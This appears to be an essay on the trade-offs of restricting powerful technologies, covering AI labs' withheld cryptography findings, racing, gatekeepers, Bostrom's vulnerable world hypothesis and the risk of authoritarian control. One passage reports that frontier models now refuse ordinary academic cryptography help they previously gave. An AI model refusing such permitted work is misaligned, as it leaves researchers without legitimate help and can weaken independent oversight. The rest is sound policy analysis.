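# Restricting access to powerful technology: security, proliferation, speed and the risk of authoritarian control

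## The trade-off and its terms

Governments, companies and scientists sometimes restrict access to a technology they consider dangerous, to keep it from people who would misuse it. Since the 1930s they have kept research secret, put materials under international inspection, licensed exports, paused experiments and released products only to chosen users. But restricting a technology leaves somebody in control of it, and they may use it to dominate everyone else. Speed affects both dangers, because moving quickly can win a lead over a hostile rival but can also release an untested technology.

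### One discovery and four options

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time, and the researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Knowing about such a flaw helps defenders, who can replace the affected system, and attackers, who can read what the system was supposed to hide. Whoever finds one can publish it, share it with selected parties, give it to a government, or stop the work.

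Anthropic alone took three of those options within about five months. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affects any system in use, so publication carried little risk. In November the company first shared a set of findings on lattice cryptography privately with selected parties, as Knodel recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026). Lattice cryptography draws on a branch of mathematics behind some of the newer "post-quantum" encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic has since released that work too.

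The discovery announced in December, which is unrelated to lattices, was shared with the US government. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted officials on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

*Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, had asked the laboratories to pause their cryptographic investigations and leave further work to small teams cooperating with the agency. The two companies argued publicly against slowing research, saying that American laboratories are not the only ones and that adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway. They took the second point from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. Her paper *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser,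 2026) argues that cryptography is strong because people try to break it.

Within days, the silence had created what Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes as an "information vacuum". People speculated that widely used encryption was badly compromised or broken, and that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said publicly that he had been briefed and that the matter was a big deal, but that he could not give the details. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, presents his remarks alongside the NSA's call to "immediately accelerate" the move to new encryption and the British cyber agency's assurance that there was no immediate threat. Outsiders had no way to judge which of these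 responses the flaw warranted.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

Arguments like this one use "security" in two senses. *Security*, in the more important sense, is the protection of people from large-scale harm by attack, misuse or accident. *Information security* is the protection of designs, data or model weights (the trained numbers that make up an AI model) from theft and leaks. Protecting secrets is at best a means of protecting people, and sometimes it gets in the way. Keeping the December discovery secret delays attackers, but a hospital is safe only once somebody has replaced its vulnerable encryption, and most of the people who must do that work do not know what is wrong. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic to decrypt later. If one of them finds the flaw independently, American secrecy will not have protected those messages.

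*Proliferation* is the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, groups or individuals. *Speed* is how fast people develop and release a technology, including any deliberate delay, and *racing* means developing faster and with less care because a rival might get there first. A call to "slow down" can mean slowing development or slowing spread. A research pause slows development, so nobody has the capability yet. A withheld paper or an export ban slows spread, so somebody has the capability while others wait. Slowing development can even undo efforts to slow spread. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated in the Council's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* that Chinese AI developers were about eight months behind American ones in mid-2026. If he is right, and if the Chinese developers kept their pace, an eight-month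 American pause would leave more holders of the most advanced capability than before.

A *gatekeeper* is the state, company or international body that decides who gets access. *Authoritarian control* is rule by a person or group that the ruled can neither hold to account nor remove. This definition does not depend on how many hold the technology, since an elected government that answers to courts and voters can be the sole holder of a weapon, and twenty militias can each hold one and answer to nobody. Social Europe's *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (2026) objects to American AI policy on grounds of accountability, arguing that the state has tied itself to a few firms that answer to shareholders and not to citizens.

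The number of holders still matters, though less directly. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that a government may lose its power over an AI provider that has become too big to fail, while a more decentralised market makes access harder to control. *Power concentration* is a shift of capability and resources to a few holders who face fewer outside checks. The worry is that holders tend to become unaccountable when there are few of them.

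### How the aims conflict

Secrecy limits the spread of dangerous technology, but it also hides abuse by those who control it. An agency that knows of an undisclosed flaw in common encryption can warn the public or use the flaw to read people's messages, and outsiders will struggle to tell which it is doing. The NSA both breaks and protects codes. Grubbs reports that frontier models now refuse to help colleagues with ordinary academic cryptography that they would have helped with weeks earlier, and fears that such restrictions could let the agency suppress independent research. This fear does not show that anyone intends to do so. But independent cryptographers are the people most likely to notice that an agency is concealing a flaw, so restricting their work would weaken oversight of the agency as well as hinder attackers.

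Moving faster can widen a lead over a dangerous rival, but it leaves less time for testing. Two contributors to the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) disagree about which effect matters more. (Artificial general intelligence is AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people.) Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and that the damage will grow as AI systems become more capable. Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate, a period that a faster race would shorten.

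Kreps's argument depends on the race being transparent as well as fast, and the collection's editors note that competitive pressure may make transparency less likely. The December case slightly supports their point, since two laboratories with good reasons for silence are withholding even the dates of their discoveries. Brundage seems to have the stronger argument here, at least while the leading developers have so much to hide.

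Wide access to a powerful technology limits what the powerful can do with it, but it also arms people who want to cause harm. Mallaby points out that the only atomic bombs ever dropped in war fell while the United States had a monopoly, and suggests that a somewhat stronger Chinese AI might even be stabilising. The history supports him less than he implies, since the American monopoly lasted until 1949 and the United States dropped no bomb in war during its last four years. He also takes seriously the threat from criminals and terrorists, whom deterrence between superpowers does not restrain. He expects a Chinese developer to match Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and to release the result as an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than a hundred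 companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, because AI is making sophisticated hacking cheaper.

Mallaby divides the aims into an "AI trilemma", which he and Sebastian Elbaum set out in *Foreign Affairs* in February 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' listing. American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, keep innovation alive and calm an anxious public. These aims correspond roughly to national, economic and societal security, and a measure that serves one often harms another. The scheme is useful for sorting policies, and Mallaby uses it to complain that officials who talk endlessly about the lead over China have nothing to offer on proliferation. However, it leaves out the danger that a gatekeeper will use the technology against the people it governs. Social Europe's rival trilemma of democracy, control and competitiveness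 at least has a place for that danger.

### Where the aims agree

Some measures serve several aims at once. Consider a developer whose model weights a rival can steal. Being a year ahead is worth little to it, because the rival could have the same model within days, and its only protection is to keep running. If the weights are safe, the lead lasts, and the developer can afford to spend part of it on testing. (It may not choose to, and the same locks make its position harder to challenge.)

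Replacing weak encryption works even better. Once a bank has moved to sound new standards, a thief, a foreign spy or an official of the bank's own government can no longer use the undisclosed flaw against its future traffic. Such measures build *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm, and they don't depend on a gatekeeper staying honest.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that AI can be made safer without being slowed down. It proposes that democratic governments avoid overregulating in the short term while building the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. This eases the conflict between security and speed. It does less about the risk of authoritarian control, because a government with more capacity to regulate also has more power to restrict access, and the risk then depends on who holds that government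 to account.

### What a gatekeeper can restrict

A dangerous capability usually has a chain of ingredients, and a gatekeeper can step in at any link.

| Restricted item | Nuclear weapons | Cryptography | Biology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Bomb designs | Methods of breaking a cipher | Instructions for altering a virus | Training methods |
| Materials | Enriched uranium, plutonium | Nothing scarce | Pathogen samples | Training data |
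| Equipment | Centrifuges, reactors | Powerful computers | DNA synthesisers | Advanced chips and the machines that make them |
| Finished products | Warheads | Encryption software | Engineered organisms | Model weights |
| Use | Tests and attacks | Reading other people's messages | Release as a weapon | Help with cyberattacks |

Restrictions near the top of the table also restrict a great deal of innocent work, because the knowledge and equipment are nearly always *dual-use*, serving both beneficial and harmful purposes. Restrictions on use spare innocent work but leave the capability in place, and the gatekeeper has to catch each misuse as it happens. Companies can also restrict only part of a product. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a broad release of its Astra model in September but at first kept the model's most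 powerful hacking abilities for trusted testers.

Who controls access to a technology depends a good deal on who built it. Buchanan and Collins, two former White House officials writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, contrast AI, which private firms developed with little direct government involvement, with earlier breakthroughs such as nuclear weapons and space flight, where the state led. The company that builds a frontier model is by default the first to control access to it. But no company can hold back its competitors. Mallaby observes that if Google left AI tomorrow, progress would continue. He wants a federal authority with compulsory powers to test frontier models before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration tests medicines, and thinks a real slowdown would need the American and Chinese governments to agree. The remaining candidate for controlling access is an international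 body, usually modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Each candidate has its own interests. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) urges readers to take Anthropic's warnings about AI seriously without letting them become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories.

### Scarce material and copyable information

Proposals to withhold a technology because it is dangerous in itself predate the atomic bomb. Between the world wars, Winston Churchill and others wanted to put air power under international control, which *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* counts as one of the few broad campaigns of this kind. Nuclear physics, cryptography, biology and AI make better test cases because people in those fields have tried restrictions as well as proposing them. Physicists and governments tried secrecy and international inspection, American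 officials put encryption under export control, biologists paused their own experiments, and AI companies are now releasing models selectively. The four fields also differ physically, and those differences determine which restrictions can work.

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are scarce and take large industrial plants to make, and inspectors can visit a plant and measure what it produces. Soviet spies carried designs out of the wartime American bomb project, but the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium. Code has no such bottleneck, because a copied file works as well as the original and costs almost nothing to reproduce. If the owner releases a file and later changes their mind, everyone who has a copy still has it.

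Biology falls in between, because genetic sequences and laboratory instructions can be shared as text, but turning them into a live pathogen still takes equipment and practical skill. A biological weapons plant is also easier to disguise than a uranium plant, because it can look much like a vaccine factory. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale.

Researchers disagree about how closely AI resembles nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the standard objections to the comparison: AI is a general-purpose technology, it is digital and hard to detect, and private actors do much of the work. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add, in the RAND collection, that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so an inspector would need access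 to a state's military and economic secrets to verify anything. Hatz replies that nuclear policies that would fail for AI still offer lessons.

Many of the reviewed proposals give advanced chips the role that uranium plays in nuclear controls. Mallaby makes the same argument against people who think software can't be regulated, since training a frontier model requires huge clusters of chips, which are visible. The comparison works up to a point, but every bomb has to contain enriched uranium or plutonium, whereas a model needs its training cluster only while it is being trained. After that the weights are a file, and if someone steals or publishes them, controlling the cluster can no longer prevent the model from spreading.

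## The case for restricting access: the vulnerable world hypothesis

Enriched uranium and plutonium are scarce because of physics, not human caution. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if the physics had been different. He uses his answer to argue for keeping some technologies out of most people's hands and for policing individuals far more closely than any state does now.

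### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put a ball back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

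Bostrom's thought experiment, "easy nukes", begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose Szilard had realised that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He would want to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. The real Szilard did ask physicists to hold back results, with partial success. If the government banned physics, the dismissed physicists would try to guess why, and some would guess right. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery anyway. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might try to confiscate all glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. Bostrom's optimistic outcome is a brutal police state without electricity, and his pessimistic one is the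 collapse of law and order.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

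- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. No mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

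Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today that death toll would be about 1.2 billion, which as a share of population is more than twice the toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. By comparison, the Great Depression cut world output by 15 per cent at most. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know how much harm would justify drastic remedies, and he thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

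The hypothesis sets no time limit, so a century without devastation would not refute it. Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Bostrom's type | How devastation comes about | His example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it | "Easy nukes" | Stopping individuals before they act |
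| Type 2a | A few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so | "Safe first strike": whoever launches nuclear weapons first survives almost unharmed | Enforceable agreements between states |
| Type 2b | Great numbers of people each gain from doing a little damage, which adds up | "Worse global warming": temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3 | Rules that every state enforces |
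| Type 0 | People adopt a technology in good faith, and a hidden risk destroys them | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter | More caution before first use |

The hidden risk is less fanciful than the strangelet example makes it seem. American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo bomb, tested in 1954, would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would not contribute. Wartime scientists had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not in that one.

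Preventive policing of individuals is central only in "easy nukes", where one person whom the police miss can do intolerable harm. In "safe first strike" the danger comes from governments, and closer surveillance of their own citizens does not restrain them. It may even make wars worse, since the bloodiest ones have depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their populations. In "worse global warming" the damage builds up slowly, so a government can punish polluters afterwards and let a few escape. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an invention that lets criminal gangs grow without limit.

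The same distinction limits how far the hypothesis supports restricting access. The danger in "easy nukes" comes entirely from proliferation, but a first-strike technology is dangerous even when only two states have it.

### Four remedies

Since the hypothesis is conditional, people could escape devastation by making one of its conditions false. Bostrom considers four ways of doing this.

*Restricting technological development* would work in principle, but a general halt would require people nearly everywhere to stop inventing, and Bostrom regards permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. He is more hopeful about slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because a cheaper and smaller enrichment process would remove a barrier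 to proliferation. Researchers often answer that somebody else will do the work if they don't. Bostrom replies that work that doesn't make a discovery come sooner is wasted effort, and that even a month's delay could matter while others are building defences.

Bostrom estimates that *changing people's motives* enough to halve the apocalyptic residual (the number of would-be destroyers) would reduce the risk from "easy nukes" technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. His reason is that nobody knows how destructive such a technology would be. One user might be able to kill a million people, a billion, or everyone, and he treats each tenfold step in that number as about equally likely. Halving the number of would-be destroyers is equivalent to only about a third of a tenfold step, so if the uncertainty covers three to six steps, it changes the outcome in only 5 to 10 per cent of cases.

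That leaves *preventive policing* and *global governance*, and some vulnerabilities would need both. If a single person anywhere could start a pandemic that killed billions, every state would have to monitor its citizens closely enough to prevent it. Bostrom compares a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that harbours terrorists, and says other states would have grounds for complaint.

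*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways stronger global governance might come about during very rapid technological progress. The major powers might agree to it, or one country or coalition might become so much more powerful than everyone else that it would in practice be the world government. Bostrom accepts that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, the dominance of one superpower would be enough, which anyone worried about gatekeepers will see as a large concession.

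### The argument in steps

Bostrom does not number his premises, but the argument from "easy nukes" to surveillance needs these:

1. If technological development continues, some technology will let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction.
2. Some of the people able to use it will want to.
3. Defences will not be in place everywhere in time.
4. Controls on particular materials, equipment or information will not keep the technology from those people.
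5. Therefore devastation is extremely likely unless states can watch and stop individuals everywhere.

History gives little direct support to the first premise. *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* notes that the deadliest terrorist attack, on 11 September 2001, killed about 3,000 people, and that the deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group, the anthrax attacks of 2001, killed five. The essay still argues that a future attack could kill everyone, because attackers need less and less knowledge, talent and resources. If that is right, past death tolls are weak evidence of how deadly future attacks could be.

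But the decline isn't uniform. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, notes that nuclear weapon designs are comparatively well known, but counts only about two people who could end civilisation with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. An attacker must also make or obtain the weapons and deliver enough of them. Biology is more worrying because a pathogen spreads by itself. Bostrom imagines a world where a semi-skilled team of five could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, and thinks most cities would survive. If the same team could use that year to make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

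The premise seems plausible for biology but much weaker as a general law of technology. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opposing opinions on AI risk, records three speakers who make a similar argument about AI. They argue that it makes destructive capabilities cheaper and more accessible to people who want to cause the greatest possible harm.

### Who would want it?

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) lists several kinds of people who might want to do so. Apocalyptic terrorists believe the world must be destroyed to be saved, and future ecoterrorists might see human extinction as the way to save the biosphere. Others, like some school shooters, want to kill as many people as possible before dying. The list also includes negative utilitarians, who think ethics is about reducing suffering, because a world without people would have no human suffering.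 We can't tell from this list how many such people there are, but such motives do exist. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

In the "easy nukes" scenario, hundreds of people acting independently would devastate civilisation if each destroyed one city, even if none of them intended that overall result. They might act for revenge, for extortion or out of curiosity. Bostrom cites malicious hackers, who already shut down city services for ransom, as evidence that such motives are common enough, though he expects far fewer people to be willing to use a nuclear weapon.

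Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, part of a sceptical series, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's version of the argument. Ord says that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of people that might include somebody with "omnicidal tendencies" grows thousands or millions of times larger. The argument is weakest where it moves from a larger pool to a larger danger. People who join the pool today have usually trained for years and work among colleagues who might notice odd behaviour, and both probably filter out many would-be mass murderers. No terrorist group is believed to have possessed a nuclear weapon, although at least two wanted one. This objection weakens as the necessary skill declines, so its strength depends largely on how far the first premise is true.

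### Many actors, small probabilities

Simple arithmetic shows why the size of the pool matters. Suppose that N people are each able to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a probability p of doing so in any given year. The chance that one of them does not is 1 − p. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, and the yearly risk of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

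While the risk is small it is close to N × p, so ten times as many capable people means ten times the risk. With p at one in a million, the numbers are:

| Capable people (N) | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years | Time until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.002% | 350,000 years |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 690 years |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 69 years |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 7 years |
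| 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 8 months |

Sotos, a physician, uses the same model to estimate how long civilisations last. To gauge N, he searched PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which nearly 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. He doesn't suggest that all of them could build a weapon, and says that far fewer actually engineer organisms. But if a few innovations gave 10,000 people the ability, and each had a one in ten million chance per year of using it, the risk of civilisation ending would reach 1 per cent in about ten years.

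Nobody has measured p, and the results depend heavily on it. If p were one in a billion, those 10,000 people would take about 69,000 years to reach even odds.

The argument also depends more than it seems to on the assumption of independence, which means that learning what one person did would tell you nothing about the others. In reality an attack might inspire imitators, or frighten governments into measures that stop the next one. Would-be attackers who need accomplices are not independent either, since any member of a team may go to the police.

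A subtler problem is that our uncertainty about p applies to everyone at once. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that no capable person would ever act, and a 10 per cent chance that each has a yearly probability of one in 100,000. The average is still one in a million. But with a million capable people, the risk in the first year is about 10 per cent instead of 63, and the total risk stays at about 10 per cent however long we wait. The apparent certainty of eventual doom came partly from treating p as known. Differences between people raise the risk instead. Sotos notes that if a single capable person is certain to act, the restraint of all the others makes no difference. A 10 per cent risk of catastrophe would still justify a great deal of prevention, but it isn't what Bostrom means by "extremely likely".

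### Defences and targeted controls

Sotos argues that defences may not keep up because an attacker can switch between methods that each need their own countermeasure. If biology allowed a million different attacks and each took a year to counter, the danger would last a million years. During an outbreak, people would have to detect the attack, identify the agent, develop, test and manufacture a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, and distribute it before the disease had spread too far. Governments would also have to make the right decisions quickly.

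These are good reasons to doubt defences that work on one pathogen at a time, but weaker reasons to doubt general ones. Better air filtration, which Bostrom recommends, works even if nobody knows which virus is in the air. Whether such defences can be made cheap and widespread enough is an empirical question. The hypothesis can't settle it, because a black ball is by definition a technology that existing defences fail to contain. The third premise is therefore true of any black ball, but it isn't evidence that the urn contains one.

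The fourth premise matters most for policy. Bostrom proposes targeted measures, such as having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. Suppliers could check their customers, laboratories could vet their staff and track dangerous materials, and governments could require amateur genetic engineers to hold a licence. If only specialists can use a new technology, he thinks screening them could make a real difference for the first few years.

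He also argues that this isn't enough. Rules on dangerous pathogens differ between countries, so an attacker can go where they are lax. Existing controls focus on samples of microbes, while the danger increasingly lies in information and technique. Above all, targeted measures cover only some scenarios and may stop working as the technology becomes easier to use. In the "easy nukes" scenario they would fail immediately, because glass, metal and batteries are available everywhere.

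But "easy nukes" is a thought experiment designed to have no bottleneck. Real technologies often have one. Nuclear weapons do, and so does biology as long as an attacker has to order DNA from a company that checks the order. So the case for general surveillance requires a technology that is extremely destructive, hard to defend against, and made without any scarce ingredient that a gatekeeper could control. Such a technology may exist, and Bostrom shows that it would be terrible, but he doesn't show that it is likely.

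### What Bostrom claims about surveillance

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what thorough preventive policing might involve. Everybody wears a device around the neck with the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI systems flag suspicious activity to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

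The system would have to be extremely accurate. Bostrom suggests that more than one person in a million may belong to the undeterrable residual. At one in a million, there would be 8,000 of them in a world of eight billion people. If the system caught them all but also wrongly flagged one innocent person in ten thousand, it would flag 800,000 innocent people, a hundred for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks the public would accept locking up innocent people at that ratio after a few great cities had been destroyed, but they seem less likely to accept it beforehand.

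He nevertheless argues for considering such a system early. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how anybody could use it for mass destruction, which would leave days or hours to respond. A state could not build reliable surveillance in that time, but it could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off.

Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it could make oppression more likely. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority enforce conformity, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. If a world government adopted a bad ideology, political progress might end for good. As a partial safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate, and showing each official only the information they legitimately need. He also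 argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one from being started in a panic.

Bostrom argues that the possibility of black balls is one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, or that governments should on balance build the Panopticon, and he leaves it to others to weigh this reason against the rest. The surveillance capacity he has in mind is for suppressing acts that nearly everyone condemns, not for whatever purpose a government chooses.

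Readers can be partly excused for thinking he recommends more than this. In the summary for policymakers at the start of his paper, he writes that a general capacity to deal with such inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and he discusses the costs only much later.

### Objections and replies

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, call the hypothesis the most dramatic sign so far that an uncritical embrace of security thinking may lead to surveillance of the whole planet. They object to the idea of protecting "humanity" as if it were one thing with one interest. Somebody has to decide what humanity is and what threatens it, and they fear that a global elite would pass off its own interests as everyone's. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that they have partly misunderstood Bostrom, whose measures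 become more drastic only in proportion to the threat. That describes Bostrom's paper fairly, but it doesn't answer their objection about who decides, because somebody also has to judge how large the threat is.

Ćirković thinks the urn is a poor model because it makes invention look random, when engineers develop technologies step by step from existing ones. In his view, researchers could therefore map possible technologies in advance, identify the black balls and leave them in the urn. Bostrom partly anticipates this when he lets the balls have textures that give a clue to their colour. He also mentions that assessing risks can itself create dangerous information. A published map of the black balls, for example, would also help someone looking for one.

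Ćirković's second objection concerns the number of people who want destruction. Bostrom says little about where they come from, but Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism produces a significant fraction of them. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, surveillance that becomes oppressive will create more of the people it is meant to catch. A system that stopped nine out of ten plotters would achieve nothing if it also increased their number tenfold. The novel is not evidence of how large this effect is, and Ćirković calls for research on it. Still, Bostrom treats the apocalyptic residual as more or less fixed, which is a real gap in his argument.

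The chapter *Democratising Risk* uses the general term "response risk" for the danger that people who study existential risk will recommend remedies that do more harm than good. As a safeguard, it proposes openly stating the moral and empirical assumptions behind such recommendations and making the judgement more democratic. Applied to Bostrom's argument, this would mean estimating both the probability of a black ball and the probability that somebody captures the surveillance system, neither of which he quantifies.

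## The case against: how restriction can lead to authoritarian control

Unlike Bostrom, the economist Bryan Caplan has estimated the risk of lasting tyranny. In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he gives a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. In one scenario he finds particularly frightening, well-meaning people's exaggerated fears of doomsday persuade countries to unite, and the united government turns out to be worse than the threat.

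### Caplan's estimate

Caplan begins with the short lives of the main totalitarian regimes. On the economics website Econlib (2005), he notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. Such regimes are limited by the deaths of dictators, whose successors may be less fanatical, and by rival countries beyond their reach. A world government would have no such rivals, and a technology that let leaders rule for much longer would delay the arrival of a successor. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* highlights the same two developments in its summary of his argument. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* adds that people who suffered under a world government could not escape by moving abroad.

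When Caplan quotes the 5 per cent figure on Econlib (2008), he admits it is a guess. Spread evenly over the thousand years, it comes to about half a per cent per century, and he says he has never lost a night's sleep over the prospect. He offers a mechanism, and uses the number to show how seriously he takes it.

His case for doing less about other dangers is weaker. He argues that few problems were as intolerable as people thought at the time, and that countries that did nothing about poverty often grew rich while countries that waged "total war" on it often starved. But a government has decades to correct a mistaken poverty policy, which it would not have in an engineered pandemic. Caplan could accept this and still disagree with Bostrom, because he thinks such disasters are improbable, though nuclear war, alone among the threats in the book, made him hesitate.

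### The argument in premises

World government is the extreme case. The same worry applies to any gatekeeper, including a company, and the argument for it has four premises:

1. To keep a dangerous technology from everyone who might misuse it, a gatekeeper has to monitor people and coerce those who resist.
2. A gatekeeper that succeeds holds capabilities that nobody else has.
3. It can turn those capabilities on its rivals and on the public.
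4. Elections, courts, disobedience and foreign pressure may fail to stop it or to undo what it has done.

If all four premises hold, restricting access can lead to authoritarian control, even if the gatekeeper didn't plan it. Each premise is open to a serious objection.

Those who restrict a technology can often monitor materials instead of people. An inspector who measures the plutonium in a plant does not need to read anyone's letters, and the households that use a reactor's electricity need no supervision. Some protections, such as better air filtration, require no monitoring. A contributor to the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on Bostrom's hypothesis, also suggests very good vaccines and protective equipment.

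This objection works well for uranium but badly for computers. Chips have many harmless uses, so a gatekeeper who wants to stop only the dangerous ones has to find out what people are doing with them. This becomes more intrusive as the number of machines grows. Few people would mind inspections of the few dozen largest computing clusters, but checking every computer that could run a dangerous open-weight model would bother almost everyone.

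**Exclusive capabilities.** Restriction does not have to create a monopoly. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons for all its members, including the governments that enforce it. A gatekeeper can also share a capability with several parties who watch one another. The premise that restriction creates exclusive capabilities therefore describes badly designed restrictions better than restriction in general. But a total ban is an option mainly for things that nobody needs. If a technology is very useful, somebody will want to keep using it, and the rules then determine who can.

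**Use against rivals and the public.** Freely available technology helps autocrats too. A dictator can buy cameras on the open market and download an open-weight model to sort through intercepted messages. Denying certain tools to police states might therefore protect people from authoritarian control, and releasing everything might make that control easier.

That seems right for surveillance. A list of dissidents is useful to someone with a police force, while dissidents would gain much less from a list of police officers. The argument is less convincing for hacking or political strategy, where opponents with equally good tools can defend themselves. Exclusive access gives a gatekeeper an advantage over everyone else, and wide access reduces that advantage even when it doesn't make the autocrat any weaker.

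Exclusive access can also be dangerous before anyone abuses it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the fear that AI will give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way in everything indefinitely. They doubt this is possible, because the United States would have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack to a bearable level. But rival governments might believe it is possible and attack first.

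American promises of restraint might not reassure rivals. The penalty for breaking a promise could look large now but trivial once AI had made the United States vastly richer. The officials who made the promise might also leave office, or change their minds once they had the power. Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible if rivals are unsure what the United States can or wants to do, because a modest gain in confidence might then be enough to prevent a war.

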